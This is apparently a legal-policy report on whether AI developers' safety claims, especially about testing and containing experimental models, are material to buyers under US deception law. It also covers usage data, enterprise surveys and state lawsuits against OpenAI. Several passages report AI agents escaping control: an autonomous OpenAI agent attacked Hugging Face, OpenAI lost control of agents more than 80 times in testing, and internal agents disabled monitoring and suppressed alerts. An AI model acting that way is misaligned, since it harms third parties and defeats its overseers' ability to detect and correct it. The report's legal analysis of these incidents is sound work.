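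However, the dispute was about surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, not about whether either company tested its models for dangerous capabilities or kept its experiments contained. An American user might also fear surveillance for her own sake. Autonomous weapons are closer to this report's subject, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. But a user can object to a machine deciding whom to kill without worrying that an experimental model will escape from a laboratory.

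*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge makes the overlap Anthropic claims between its mission and its commercial interests look more real than critics had assumed. That would help a plaintiff argue that the mission claim is material, since people seem to have rewarded a company for appearing principled. But the surge doesn't show which principles they had in mind, and the political quarrel makes that hard to tell.

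Users were also reacting to companies' conduct, not to learning that a company had lied. Their reaction would be most useful as evidence in a case about a false statement on the same subject. If a developer announced that it had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance, but had secretly agreed to it, how users reacted in February would be strong evidence that the lie was material.

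OpenAI's response would also help in such a case. Altman admitted within days that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In Kraft, the FTC treated Kraft's own view of what influenced its customers as evidence of materiality. Altman's apology is weaker evidence than a sales memo, though, because he was trying to reassure his employees as well as his customers.

### Anthropic's revised framework and the June shutdown

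Anthropic revised its safety framework the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. The revision dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if the company could not guarantee they were safe. Digiday, one of the few outlets to connect the two events, concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see" rather than the fine print.

Claude's daily users nearly tripled the month after that pledge disappeared. If many customers had chosen Claude because of the pledge, some should have left. An AI company could fairly cite this growth as evidence that few consumers follow the details of a safety framework.

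Claude's user totals are poor evidence of whether consumers would care about the policy revision if they knew of it, because the two events pushed usage in opposite directions at almost the same time. If 5 percent of Claude's February users had left over the revision, their departure would have lowered March growth in daily users from 172 percent to the actual 167, a difference nobody could have noticed in the totals. Anyone who did read the new policy may also have agreed with GovAI that candor was better than a promise the company would not keep.

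In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The Next Web wrote that the clash appeared to have helped Claude with consumers, but the card data it reported stopped in mid-May, before the order. Apptopia estimates that Claude's daily US users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4 percent by August. That decline isn't good evidence of concern about safety either, because customers had also lost access to the models.

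### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July disclosure is a better test because it directly concerned containment. On July 16, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

ChatGPT's users did not leave in visible numbers. Nine days after the announcement, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported from internal company data that the service had close to a billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. It has since passed a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent in the part of the quarter with available figures, according to a Financial Times report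 quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The newspaper attributed the increase to the release of GPT-5.6 in July. That revenue includes business customers, but the growth suggests that a better model mattered far more than the attack.

US use of chatbot apps declined over the summer. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) found that every major chatbot app except Meta AI was flat or down in July. In August, the first full month after the attack was disclosed, daily users of the leading apps fell another 3.4 percent, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was merging with another product. But Apptopia described this as the third monthly fall in a row, so the decline began before the disclosure.

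Claude did not benefit as it had in March. Its daily users fell 7 percent in August, about twice as fast as the category, and its downloads were 57 percent below their March high. Claude was the obvious choice for ChatGPT users who wanted a more careful company, so these declines suggest that not many went looking for one.

Sensor Tower's daily uninstall figures for the week after July 21 would be the fairest comparison with February, but none appear to be public. Monthly totals could easily hide a modest reaction. One percent of a billion weekly users is 10 million people, and ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen 1.7 percent in June with no comparable scandal. The totals do rule out a large exodus. This is meaningful evidence that containment is not a major reason people choose ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it influences hardly anyone.

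### Whether buyers knew, and where they could go

A plaintiff would reply that customers cannot react to news they haven't heard. In February the president denounced one AI company by name, and its main rival took over its contract. The July attack involved Hugging Face, a company that many chatbot users would not recognize. Apptopia considered the fight over data centers the most prominent AI story of the summer, and its August review discussed a possible backlash against chatbots without mentioning Hugging Face. No published survey appears to have asked ChatGPT users whether they knew about the attack.

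This reply is good because materiality depends on how a claim would affect the people who encounter it. If only a few percent of subscribers understood what had happened, the steady totals are weak evidence of how subscribers would respond to an accurate account of OpenAI's containment. The same reply applies to Anthropic's revised framework, which probably reached even fewer customers.

The other reply is that unhappy customers in July had no safer company to turn to. In February, anyone who disliked OpenAI's contract could move to the company that had just refused one, but a subscriber in July might have believed OpenAI's argument that every major laboratory faces the same danger.

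This reply is riskier for the plaintiff, who must concede that the truth about containment may not change what people buy. But a developer that wrongly announced that its experiments could not escape would appear to offer worried customers the safer choice they lacked in July. Customers' behavior in February suggests that some people will switch when they can see a clear difference between two companies.

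App data also doesn't show whether people who keep using a product become more cautious with it. A subscriber who read about the attack might keep ChatGPT but refuse to connect it to her email or her employer's files. She would still appear in the totals as a satisfied user.

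## What business and government buyers weigh

Companies and public agencies often put in writing how much access they will give an AI agent, while app data can't show how much a worried customer gives. They question suppliers before buying, set conditions in contracts and record who approved the purchase. These documents could be better evidence of materiality than download counts, if deception law protects the organizations that write them.

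### When a business is a consumer

Section 5 does not limit "consumers" to individuals, and the FTC has brought cases in areas such as small business lending and payment processing, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers*. Judge Cole was the first to rule on whether businesses can be consumers, in *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008).

The FTC's complaint in that case described how NorVergence rented small businesses, churches and other nonprofits a "Matrix" box that would supposedly cut their phone and internet bills. The box was a standard line splitter that cost NorVergence no more than $1,300, but a five-year rental could cost $60,000 to $120,000. IFC, a finance company, bought about 800 of the rental contracts and kept demanding payment after NorVergence collapsed. IFC argued that these customers were not consumers, and the contracts stated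 that the equipment was not for personal or household use.

Cole ruled that the customers were consumers. He relied partly on deference to the FTC, which courts no longer give in the same way. He also noted that Congress had defined "consumer" narrowly in other statutes, such as one on warranties for household goods, but not in Section 5. That argument still holds without deference. He described the idea that businesses can fend for themselves as "commercial Darwinism" and left it to Congress to adopt or reject.

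The ruling concerned small businesses and nonprofits, and the FTC reports that its settlement with IFC covered finance contracts of up to $250,000. A small accounting firm that subscribes to ChatGPT would easily fit within both. A global bank with its own lawyers is a less obvious candidate for the agency's help, although Cole's reading of the statute sets no size limit.

### How expertise changes the analysis

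The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its intended audience, so it would read a developer's answers to a bank's security team as a reasonable security specialist would. Such a specialist knows that sandboxes can fail and that the company set its High capability threshold itself. A heading about containing models in sandboxes would not mislead her, though an ordinary subscriber might take it to mean that escapes are impossible.

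She is also far more likely than a subscriber to read a safety framework, and a change in its wording could alter what she recommends. Her expertise therefore makes it easier to prove that a specific claim was material, although it also makes it harder to prove that a vague one was misleading.

Some expert buyers can check some of a developer's claims themselves. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test a Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before the Pentagon puts it into operation, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Such a buyer has less need to rely on the developer's testing claim. But it can't test the security of the developer's research network in a comparable way, so it has to take the containment claim largely on trust.

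An accurate contract does not necessarily undo a misleading sales pitch. The FTC says a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. By then, the pitch might have put the supplier on a shortlist it would not otherwise have made.

### Business buyers in four states

California lets businesses sue under its Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. In *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007), however, the California Court of Appeal held that a company could not sue under the statute over contracts that involved neither the general public nor individual consumers. A small firm that accepted a chatbot's standard terms therefore has a better case than a bank that negotiated its own terms. This limit does not apply to suits by the attorney general.

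New York reaches a similar result by requiring a private plaintiff under section 349 to show that the conduct was "consumer-oriented". The pension funds in *Oswego* met this test because the bank had treated them like any other customer opening a savings account. A custom deal between two large companies would probably fail it. The FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025, removed this requirement for the state's attorney general, who can now also act against deception aimed at businesses.

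Massachusetts has a separate section of chapter 93A for disputes between businesses, which requires that the deception occur primarily and substantially within the state. Courts also expect businesses to tolerate more than consumers do, and have asked whether the conduct would raise the eyebrow of someone used to the "rough and tumble" of commerce. A knowingly false answer to a direct question would probably meet that test, though an exaggerated sales presentation might not.

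The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act counts companies and the state's own agencies as consumers, but it excludes any business with assets of $25 million or more, which makes almost any bank too large to sue under it. It also excludes most transactions above $500,000.

In California, New York and Texas, the businesses that can most easily bring private suits are the ones least likely to have read a safety framework. A large buyer that did read one may have to rely on a public enforcer, its contract or ordinary fraud law.

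### What executives say they look for

In July 2026, Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 3,003 American managers who influence business decisions. They rated the importance of 12 factors in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78 percent called accuracy and quality very important. Security, privacy and data handling followed at 75 percent, and legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73 percent. Total cost ranked eighth, at 52 percent.

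The survey also covered past decisions, which are better evidence than ratings of importance. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the previous year, 48 percent gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, almost as many as cited better performance. Only 22 percent cited lower cost. Business buyers evidently act on facts about a supplier that don't show in a model's answers.

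Other surveys show a similar order of priorities. Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports that 52 percent of 876 decision-makers prioritized a vendor's experience with AI, 51 percent its handling of data and 45 percent its price. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026) covered 306 senior IT and AI executives and also found that organizations were prioritizing security. All three firms sell research to companies, so they have some interest in presenting buyers as discerning.

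Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In Morning Consult's survey, 73 percent of respondents called compliance requirements very important, but only 17 percent of Futurum's respondents prioritized expertise in regulatory compliance. A buyer may insist that a product be lawful without wanting legal expertise from the seller.

"Security" in these surveys mostly means protecting the buyer's own data. A company wants to know whether its files could leak, who can read its employees' prompts and whether the supplier trains models on them. Safeguards against biological weapons don't address these concerns. In Morning Consult's survey, 45 percent of managers at the largest companies said they were likely to move more of their use to open-source or self-hosted models. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control over its data, but the developer can no longer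 monitor use or withdraw the model if it is dangerous. A company can therefore care a lot about security and still prefer a product with fewer safeguards against catastrophe.

Of these surveys, *AI Radar 2026* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, comes closest to covering loss of control. BCG asked more than 2,000 executives to name the three AI risks that concerned them most. Fifty-three percent chose data privacy and cybersecurity, and 41 percent chose "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions". Most of the latter were probably thinking of a system in their own company that denies a loan for reasons nobody can explain, rather than an experimental model escaping from a laboratory. BCG also asked about concerns in general, not about purchases.

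Morning Consult surveyed managers from July 21, the day OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, to July 24, so the responses are unlikely to reflect a considered reaction to the attack. Surveying the same managers again about whether the attack changed their choice of supplier, or the access they give to agents, would be much more useful.

Supplier choice is also a crude measure of whether safety claims matter to buyers, because most large companies buy from several suppliers. A survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in OpenAI, found that 78 percent of their companies used OpenAI's models in production (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*) and 44 percent used Anthropic's (a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*), so at least 22 percent used both. Such a company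 could respond to a safety claim by changing which supplier's agents are allowed to access its source code, while still buying from both.

### What buyers ask for in writing

When a purchasing team asks a supplier about model safety and has someone review the answer, it spends time and money, which is strong evidence that the answer matters to the buyer. A survey response is weaker evidence, because an executive can tick "very important" without giving anything up. By asking, the buyer also lets the supplier know that it cares about safety, which matters under the Restatement's definition of materiality. The subscriber in the earlier example had to write OpenAI an unusual letter to put the company on notice, but business customers do this routinely in supplier questionnaires.

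A question that a buyer wrote for AI developers, and followed up when the reply was evasive, is much stronger evidence of materiality than a question on a standard form. Many questionnaires are long templates that buyers send to every software supplier, and buyers file some of the answers without reviewing them. A court would want to know whether a bad answer had ever stopped a purchase, lowered a score or led the buyer to restrict a product.

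Contract terms are even stronger evidence, because a buyer may have to give up something else to get them. If a company pays more for a supplier's promise to report any escape within 24 hours, it has put a value on that information. However, many contracts include a clause that replaces all earlier promises with the written agreement. That clause may hurt a private plaintiff who relied on a developer's website, but it does not bind the FTC.

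Buyers can also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organizations should manage the risks of the AI they make or use, including effects on society. Auditors check that the organization has a suitable process and follows it. They do not certify that a given model is safe or that a sandbox works. The certificate covers only the activities the organization submits for audit, so a developer could truthfully show it to a customer even if the audit excluded its research network. Demand for the certificate is evidence that buyers care about process claims in general, but only weak evidence that they care about containment claims.

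Federal purchasing rules are somewhat more relevant to the testing claim. In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying large language models to request each developer's acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards. Developers commonly publish their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards. But the memorandum's purpose was to secure truthful and ideologically neutral AI, so an agency might collect a system card without caring about the tests related to biological weapons. California similarly requires bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell and requires its departments to assess the risk, but the assessment focuses on how the department itself intends to use the AI.

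The government's vetting of Anthropic before their dispute also focused on security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes an 18-month review for a Top Secret facility clearance and a separate authorization under FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Because both protect the government's information, they provide little evidence about whether federal buyers wanted Anthropic to control catastrophic risks.

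### The Pentagon's objection to safety limits

The Pentagon made a written demand for fewer safeguards. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a term allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military customers, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

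Two courts have since disagreed about whether the designations were legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and its request was still pending on November 20, when the legal publication Lawfare published Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

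If Lin is right that the designation was a punishment for speech, it is poor evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from a product. The January order is better evidence because it came before the open break with Anthropic and applied to every supplier. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

Even so, the limits did not outweigh everything else. The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years with the restrictions in place. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his deputies wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. A fact can be material to a customer who buys anyway, as *Falcone* suggests, but this history would help a company accused of deception argue that such limits were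 not material.

The two restrictions also don't closely resemble the sample claims. They were purely contractual limits on use, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. A closer example is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. Disease experts need to ask about dangerous diseases, so built-in safeguards can directly affect whether a product is useful to them.

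Other businesses reacted to the dispute mainly out of fear of the government. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Nothing in the court's account suggests that these customers objected to Anthropic's safety practices.

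Businesses may have a selfish reason to care about catastrophic-risk safety claims, because a firm that builds its work around one model suffers if the government cuts off the supplier. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June, when they lost access to its two most powerful models. A serious escape by a model from a laboratory could provoke a similar order. A buyer deciding how heavily to depend on a developer could therefore want the truth about its containment measures, even if an escape would endanger only strangers.

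### Claims that drive buyers away

A claim can be material even if it drives buyers away. Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses all detailed questions about pathogens, but it never switched that safeguard on. A vaccine company reads the announcement and buys a rival's model, though the developer's would have suited it better. The false claim has changed the company's decision, just as it would change the decision of a customer who wanted strict safeguards.

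Conversely, if a developer promised the Pentagon a model without restrictions but secretly trained it to refuse certain orders, the promise would clearly be material. The first evidence of this would be the Pentagon's January order.

Buyers driven away by a claim would have trouble suing over it, though. The vaccine company paid the deceptive developer nothing, so it would struggle to show in California that it had lost money because of the claim. The FTC would not have to show such a loss, but it would have to explain why a company would promote a feature that drives customers away, since the presumption that express claims are material assumes that sellers expect their claims to help sales. The usual explanation would be that the company expected to attract more buyers than it lost, or to please regulators. If the aim was to please regulators, the presumption would be weaker and the FTC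 would need evidence from the buyers themselves.

### A bank asks about monitoring

In this invented example, a bank plans to let a developer's coding agents work on its payment software. Federal banking regulators said in 2023 guidance that they expect banks to investigate important suppliers before signing and to monitor them afterward, so the bank sends the developer a questionnaire. One question reads, "Are the AI agents you use internally isolated and monitored?" The developer answers with the containment claim, saying that it runs experiments in sandboxes and that automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes. But its monitors skip one experiment in five, and the staff who wrote the answer know it.

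Each sentence is arguably true, because the developer does use sandboxes and its monitors are meant to work that quickly. But the bank asked about "the AI agents you use internally", so a reasonable security specialist would take the answer to cover all or nearly all of them. She would not take it as a guarantee against escapes. The answer is a half-truth, and her expertise wouldn't help her detect it because only the developer knows about the gap.

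The bank scores suppliers out of 100 and sends any supplier scoring below 80 to a committee that can reject the purchase. The developer received 84 points, including the full 10 for monitoring. An honest answer would have earned 3 points for monitoring, for a total of 77. The misleading answer therefore let the developer avoid a review that might have lost it the sale. The committee might instead have approved the purchase but kept the agents away from live payment systems, and that restriction would also make the answer material.

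The developer could not plausibly say that it was addressing regulators or researchers, because it was answering a customer to win a contract. That is very close to the situation the Supreme Court had in mind when it linked promotion to buyers' interests. The developer's best defense would be evidence from other buyers. If 40 similar banks had received a candid answer and all had signed on the same terms with the same access, the customer's question would look like a formality.

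The bank also has a reason to treat the containment claim much like an ordinary security claim, which the accountant with a ChatGPT subscription largely lacks. If a developer stores a customer's code or passwords on systems that an escaped agent could reach, poor containment threatens the customer's data, and executives consistently rank data security near the top of their concerns.

The FTC could bring the case if a court applied Cole's reasoning to a buyer this large, and New York's attorney general could use the state's amended statute. The bank itself has fewer options under consumer law. Texas excludes it because of its assets, and California might exclude it because it negotiated its own contract. The bank would be in a much better position if it had attached the questionnaire to the contract and required the developer to warrant that its answers were complete. It could then sue without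 relying on consumer law, and the dispute would be about whether the answer was true and what loss it caused.

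## The companies' own marketing and the lawsuits that cite it

A company chooses the subject of its advertisements, but not of the supplier questionnaires its customers send. A court can treat that choice as evidence of what matters to buyers, as with Kraft's cheese and Kwikset's locks. An AI company that sells its products on safety therefore helps to prove that its safety claims are material. Florida's attorney general has already used OpenAI's marketing against it in this way, though in a case about harm to ChatGPT's users, not catastrophic risk.

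### What OpenAI and its rivals advertise

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges in his *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable to attract more users. He cites a page on OpenAI's website where the company defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones" and calls it "core to our mission", which is very close to the mission claim. He also cites posts on OpenAI's LinkedIn account, including one with the line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

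The line about teenagers is a sales message. OpenAI presumably wrote it to influence parents who are deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT, so it is strong evidence that OpenAI thinks some buyers care about safety. But these parents are worried about their own children, so the line is weak evidence about whether they would also pay for safeguards that protect strangers.

Most of the advertisements Uthmeier describes promote what ChatGPT can do. In a campaign called "Generations of Farming", ChatGPT helps a family run a 2,000-acre farm by mapping seed plantings and diagnosing crop problems. In another, it helps a family tamale business with computer code, prices and staff. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and in July 2025 OpenAI announced that its ChatGPT agent beat people at realistic data science tasks by a wide margin.

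OpenAI could argue that these campaigns show what it thinks customers want, which is help with their work. The argument has some force, because advertising is expensive and companies don't usually spend money advertising things that buyers ignore. But advertisers also leave out things that matter a great deal to buyers. Airlines seldom advertise that their planes don't crash, because passengers take safety for granted and would rather not think about crashes. An AI company has a similar reason not to mention the risk of a model escaping human control in its commercials.

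Anthropic gives safety more prominence in its marketing. It describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", a phrase the FTC quoted in its July proposal, which lists safety with two qualities that buyers plainly want. But a customer would probably take "safe" to mean that Claude won't harm her or mishandle her work, not that Anthropic has protected the world from biological weapons. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements attacked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, not for its safety record. Elon Musk's xAI has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking", a quality that some buyers associate with fewer restrictions.

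The material companies publish when they launch a model is the closest they come to advertising catastrophic-risk safety claims. When a company puts such a claim next to a way to buy the product, it is harder for the company to argue that it was addressing only regulators. OpenAI did this with the "Try ChatGPT" link on *Path to Astra*, but the link is part of the website's standard header, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI wrote the post to win customers.

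Internal records would be more revealing than these public examples, as Nestlé's market research was in *Falcone*. Uthmeier cites no such research by OpenAI, but he could not use the lawsuit to demand it until after he had filed his complaint. The most useful records would be customer surveys, tests of different wording on a web page, and sales staff's notes on why customers signed or declined.

### Warnings from the same companies

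AI executives also warn the public that their technology could be disastrous. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026, and their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, collects many of these warnings. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that great companies would appear in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A Google DeepMind paper on advanced AI discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has spoken of the need to keep control of superintelligent systems.

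A company accused of deception could point out that customers heard its warnings and subscribed anyway, but some may have subscribed because it also assured them that it was taking precautions. For those customers, the warning is the reason the assurance matters. A manufacturer that told parents car seats often fail in a crash, then promised that it had tested its own, could hardly call the promise immaterial. The comparison favors the plaintiff too much in one respect, since a car seat protects the buyer's own child.

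Warnings about a model's dangers can also advertise its abilities. A model that might break into well-defended computer systems is good at programming, so a warning about that risk may attract customers who want the programming ability rather than the safeguards. A company's constant talk of catastrophe therefore does not prove that it thinks safety attracts buyers.

Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, also warned investors in the registration statement it amended on November 10. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the company stated that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover.

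Securities law requires companies to disclose their main risks, so this statement is weaker evidence of what customers want than a voluntary advertisement would be. Investors also have their own reason to care, because a catastrophe could destroy the value of their shares even if no customer had ever thought about Anthropic's safeguards.

A registration statement's claims about reputation and customer trust are more relevant to deception law. A company that tells investors it could lose customers after a safety failure will struggle to convince a judge that customers don't care about safety. But lawyers fill these documents with every risk they can think of, to protect the company if its share price falls, and a statement that customers "could" leave is much weaker evidence than internal research finding that they would.

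### Florida's suit over harm to users

Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in state court in Highlands County. At a news conference, he accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the product's dangers, according to Fortune (2026). He described the case as the first by a state against OpenAI and its chief executive. His complaint makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design, violations of children's privacy and public nuisance. Only two are mainly about false statements, one for deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection statute and one for fraud.

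The deceptive-practices claim covers the representations below.

| What OpenAI represented, according to Florida | Why Florida calls it misleading | Closest sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe, and safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information | Mission |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit | Testing |
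| ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks | Its answers are often inaccurate | None |
| ChatGPT has human characteristics | It is software that imitates emotion and speaks in the first person | None |

Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers, particularly to children. It alleges that OpenAI misled Florida consumers, including those who use the free version. Uthmeier treats free users as customers because they give OpenAI valuable data in exchange for the service. This helps avoid a difficulty that free users would face in a private suit in California.

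The allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned Google was about to launch a competing product and moved the GPT-4o launch to the day before. It also alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model in one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, later conceded that the process had been "squeezed".

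A developer that rushed its testing but told customers it had tested a model thoroughly would have made a false claim. But Uthmeier does not quote OpenAI telling consumers that GPT-4o's testing was adequate. He may have to argue that OpenAI implied it by calling safety core to its mission and by selling the model. Since Florida courts give great weight to the FTC's views, he could then try to use the presumption that applies when a seller knew or should have known that its claim was false.

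Florida's complaint cites one promise directly about catastrophic risk. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on AI systems that might turn against humanity, and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power. He alleges that the team got 1 or 2 percent, mostly on the oldest equipment with the worst chips, before OpenAI dissolved it.

A pledge of 20 percent is specific enough to prove false, so OpenAI could not dismiss it as puffery. Materiality would be much harder to prove, because a subscriber could not tell how much computing power the team received and would get the same answers either way. The deceptive-practices claim does not list the pledge among the representations it challenges. The pledge fits better as evidence that OpenAI's claim about its mission was false, since a company that deprives its alignment researchers of computing power has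 given customers a misleading account of its priorities.

### How Florida pleads that safety matters to buyers

In the fraud claim, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT's safety is "material as to whether consumers in Florida choose to subscribe" or use the product, that OpenAI promoted safety in its marketing to induce them to do so, and that they relied on it. The deceptive-practices claim contains no equivalent sentence. There, he alleges that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers "to the consumers' detriment", which is the wording Florida courts use, and that OpenAI withheld "material dangers" to children.

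The difference probably reflects the law of fraud, which requires a material falsehood and reliance on it. Florida's fraud claim may be the closest any state has come to asserting in court that AI safety claims affect what people buy, but it concerns only whether ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Hardly anyone disputes what a ruling for Florida would establish, that parents care about a product that might hurt their children.

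Uthmeier's evidence for the assertion is mostly the marketing itself. He cites no surveys, sales figures or customers who subscribed because of a safety claim. He does describe a man who had come to believe that he was making a mathematical breakthrough, and who upgraded to the paid version of ChatGPT after the chatbot told him he needed it to develop his theory. A false statement affected that purchase, but it was about mathematics and came from the chatbot, not OpenAI's marketing department.

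Florida's account of OpenAI's motives complicates its own case. Uthmeier quotes Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, as writing when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Evidence that OpenAI sacrificed safety for growth also suggests that the company thought customers wanted new features, and OpenAI could use it to argue that customers never chose ChatGPT for its safety.

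Claiming to be safe costs much less than being safe. A company might believe that customers want both a better model and a careful developer, and find that it can satisfy the second wish by publishing safety claims. Cutting testing while keeping the claims is therefore what one would expect from a company that thinks its customers care about safety but can't check whether the claims are true.

The state also quotes many of Altman's warnings about catastrophe, including his fear of an AI that could design new pathogens, mainly to show that OpenAI knew its technology was dangerous. In the defective design claim, for instance, Uthmeier notes that OpenAI itself has said the potential harms include human extinction. He does not allege that OpenAI hid that possibility from subscribers, which would be hard to argue because he quotes Altman's public statements about it.

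Florida wants a jury trial, an order against further misrepresentation and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. In summarizing the case, the state's Attorney General said the company "ignored internal and external safety warnings". No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the statements was material.

### The other states

By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. They allege that the chatbot hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and other vulnerable people.

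Part of this alleged deception comes from the chatbot's conversations rather than from company statements about safety. A user who believes that ChatGPT cares about her may follow its advice or keep using it longer, so the belief's effect on her conduct is easy to see. The states can make that argument without showing that anyone read a safety framework, and winning it would not help a later plaintiff prove that the framework was material.

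Arizona presents its case more directly as one about safety claims. The Attorney General's press release is titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and the claims concern the safety of ChatGPT itself. Arizona can argue that its statute does not require it to prove that a false statement was material. If a court accepted that argument in a case about teenagers, the ruling would apply equally to a later case about biological weapons, where the state would need the argument much more.

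In October, OpenAI told the states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. This response disputes whether the safety statements were false rather than whether they mattered. Arguing that parents don't care whether a chatbot is safe for their children would embarrass OpenAI and gain it little. In a case about experimental models, it could deny materiality without that embarrassment.

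### California's suit over internal experiments

California's suit is much closer to the sample claims. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed it on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

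California Attorney General Rob Bonta is challenging OpenAI's assurances that it could contain its models. He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. He calls these assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

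He supports this with OpenAI's admissions. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to Boone, OpenAI had also reported in early October that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

The legal effect of OpenAI's figure of 27 incidents depends on how the company presented it. If readers would have taken it as a complete count, it was a half-truth, and OpenAI could not rely on the rule that protects companies that stay silent. If OpenAI made clear that it was describing only some of the incidents, the state has a weaker case that the company was deceptive and a better one that it was not open enough. Admissions such as the one in October help OpenAI against claims about customers who subscribed afterward,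 but they came too late to correct what earlier customers had read.

OpenAI has argued that every major laboratory faces the same challenge, and it has also defended its response to the July attack. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has since published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing similar incidents.

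In a report on August 26, before California sued, OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected customer data, how its products worked or the availability of its services. This is its most useful point on materiality because, if it is right, subscribers received a working product. Receiving a working product did not defeat the buyers' claim in *Kwikset*, but those buyers complained about the locks themselves rather than experiments in the manufacturer's laboratory.

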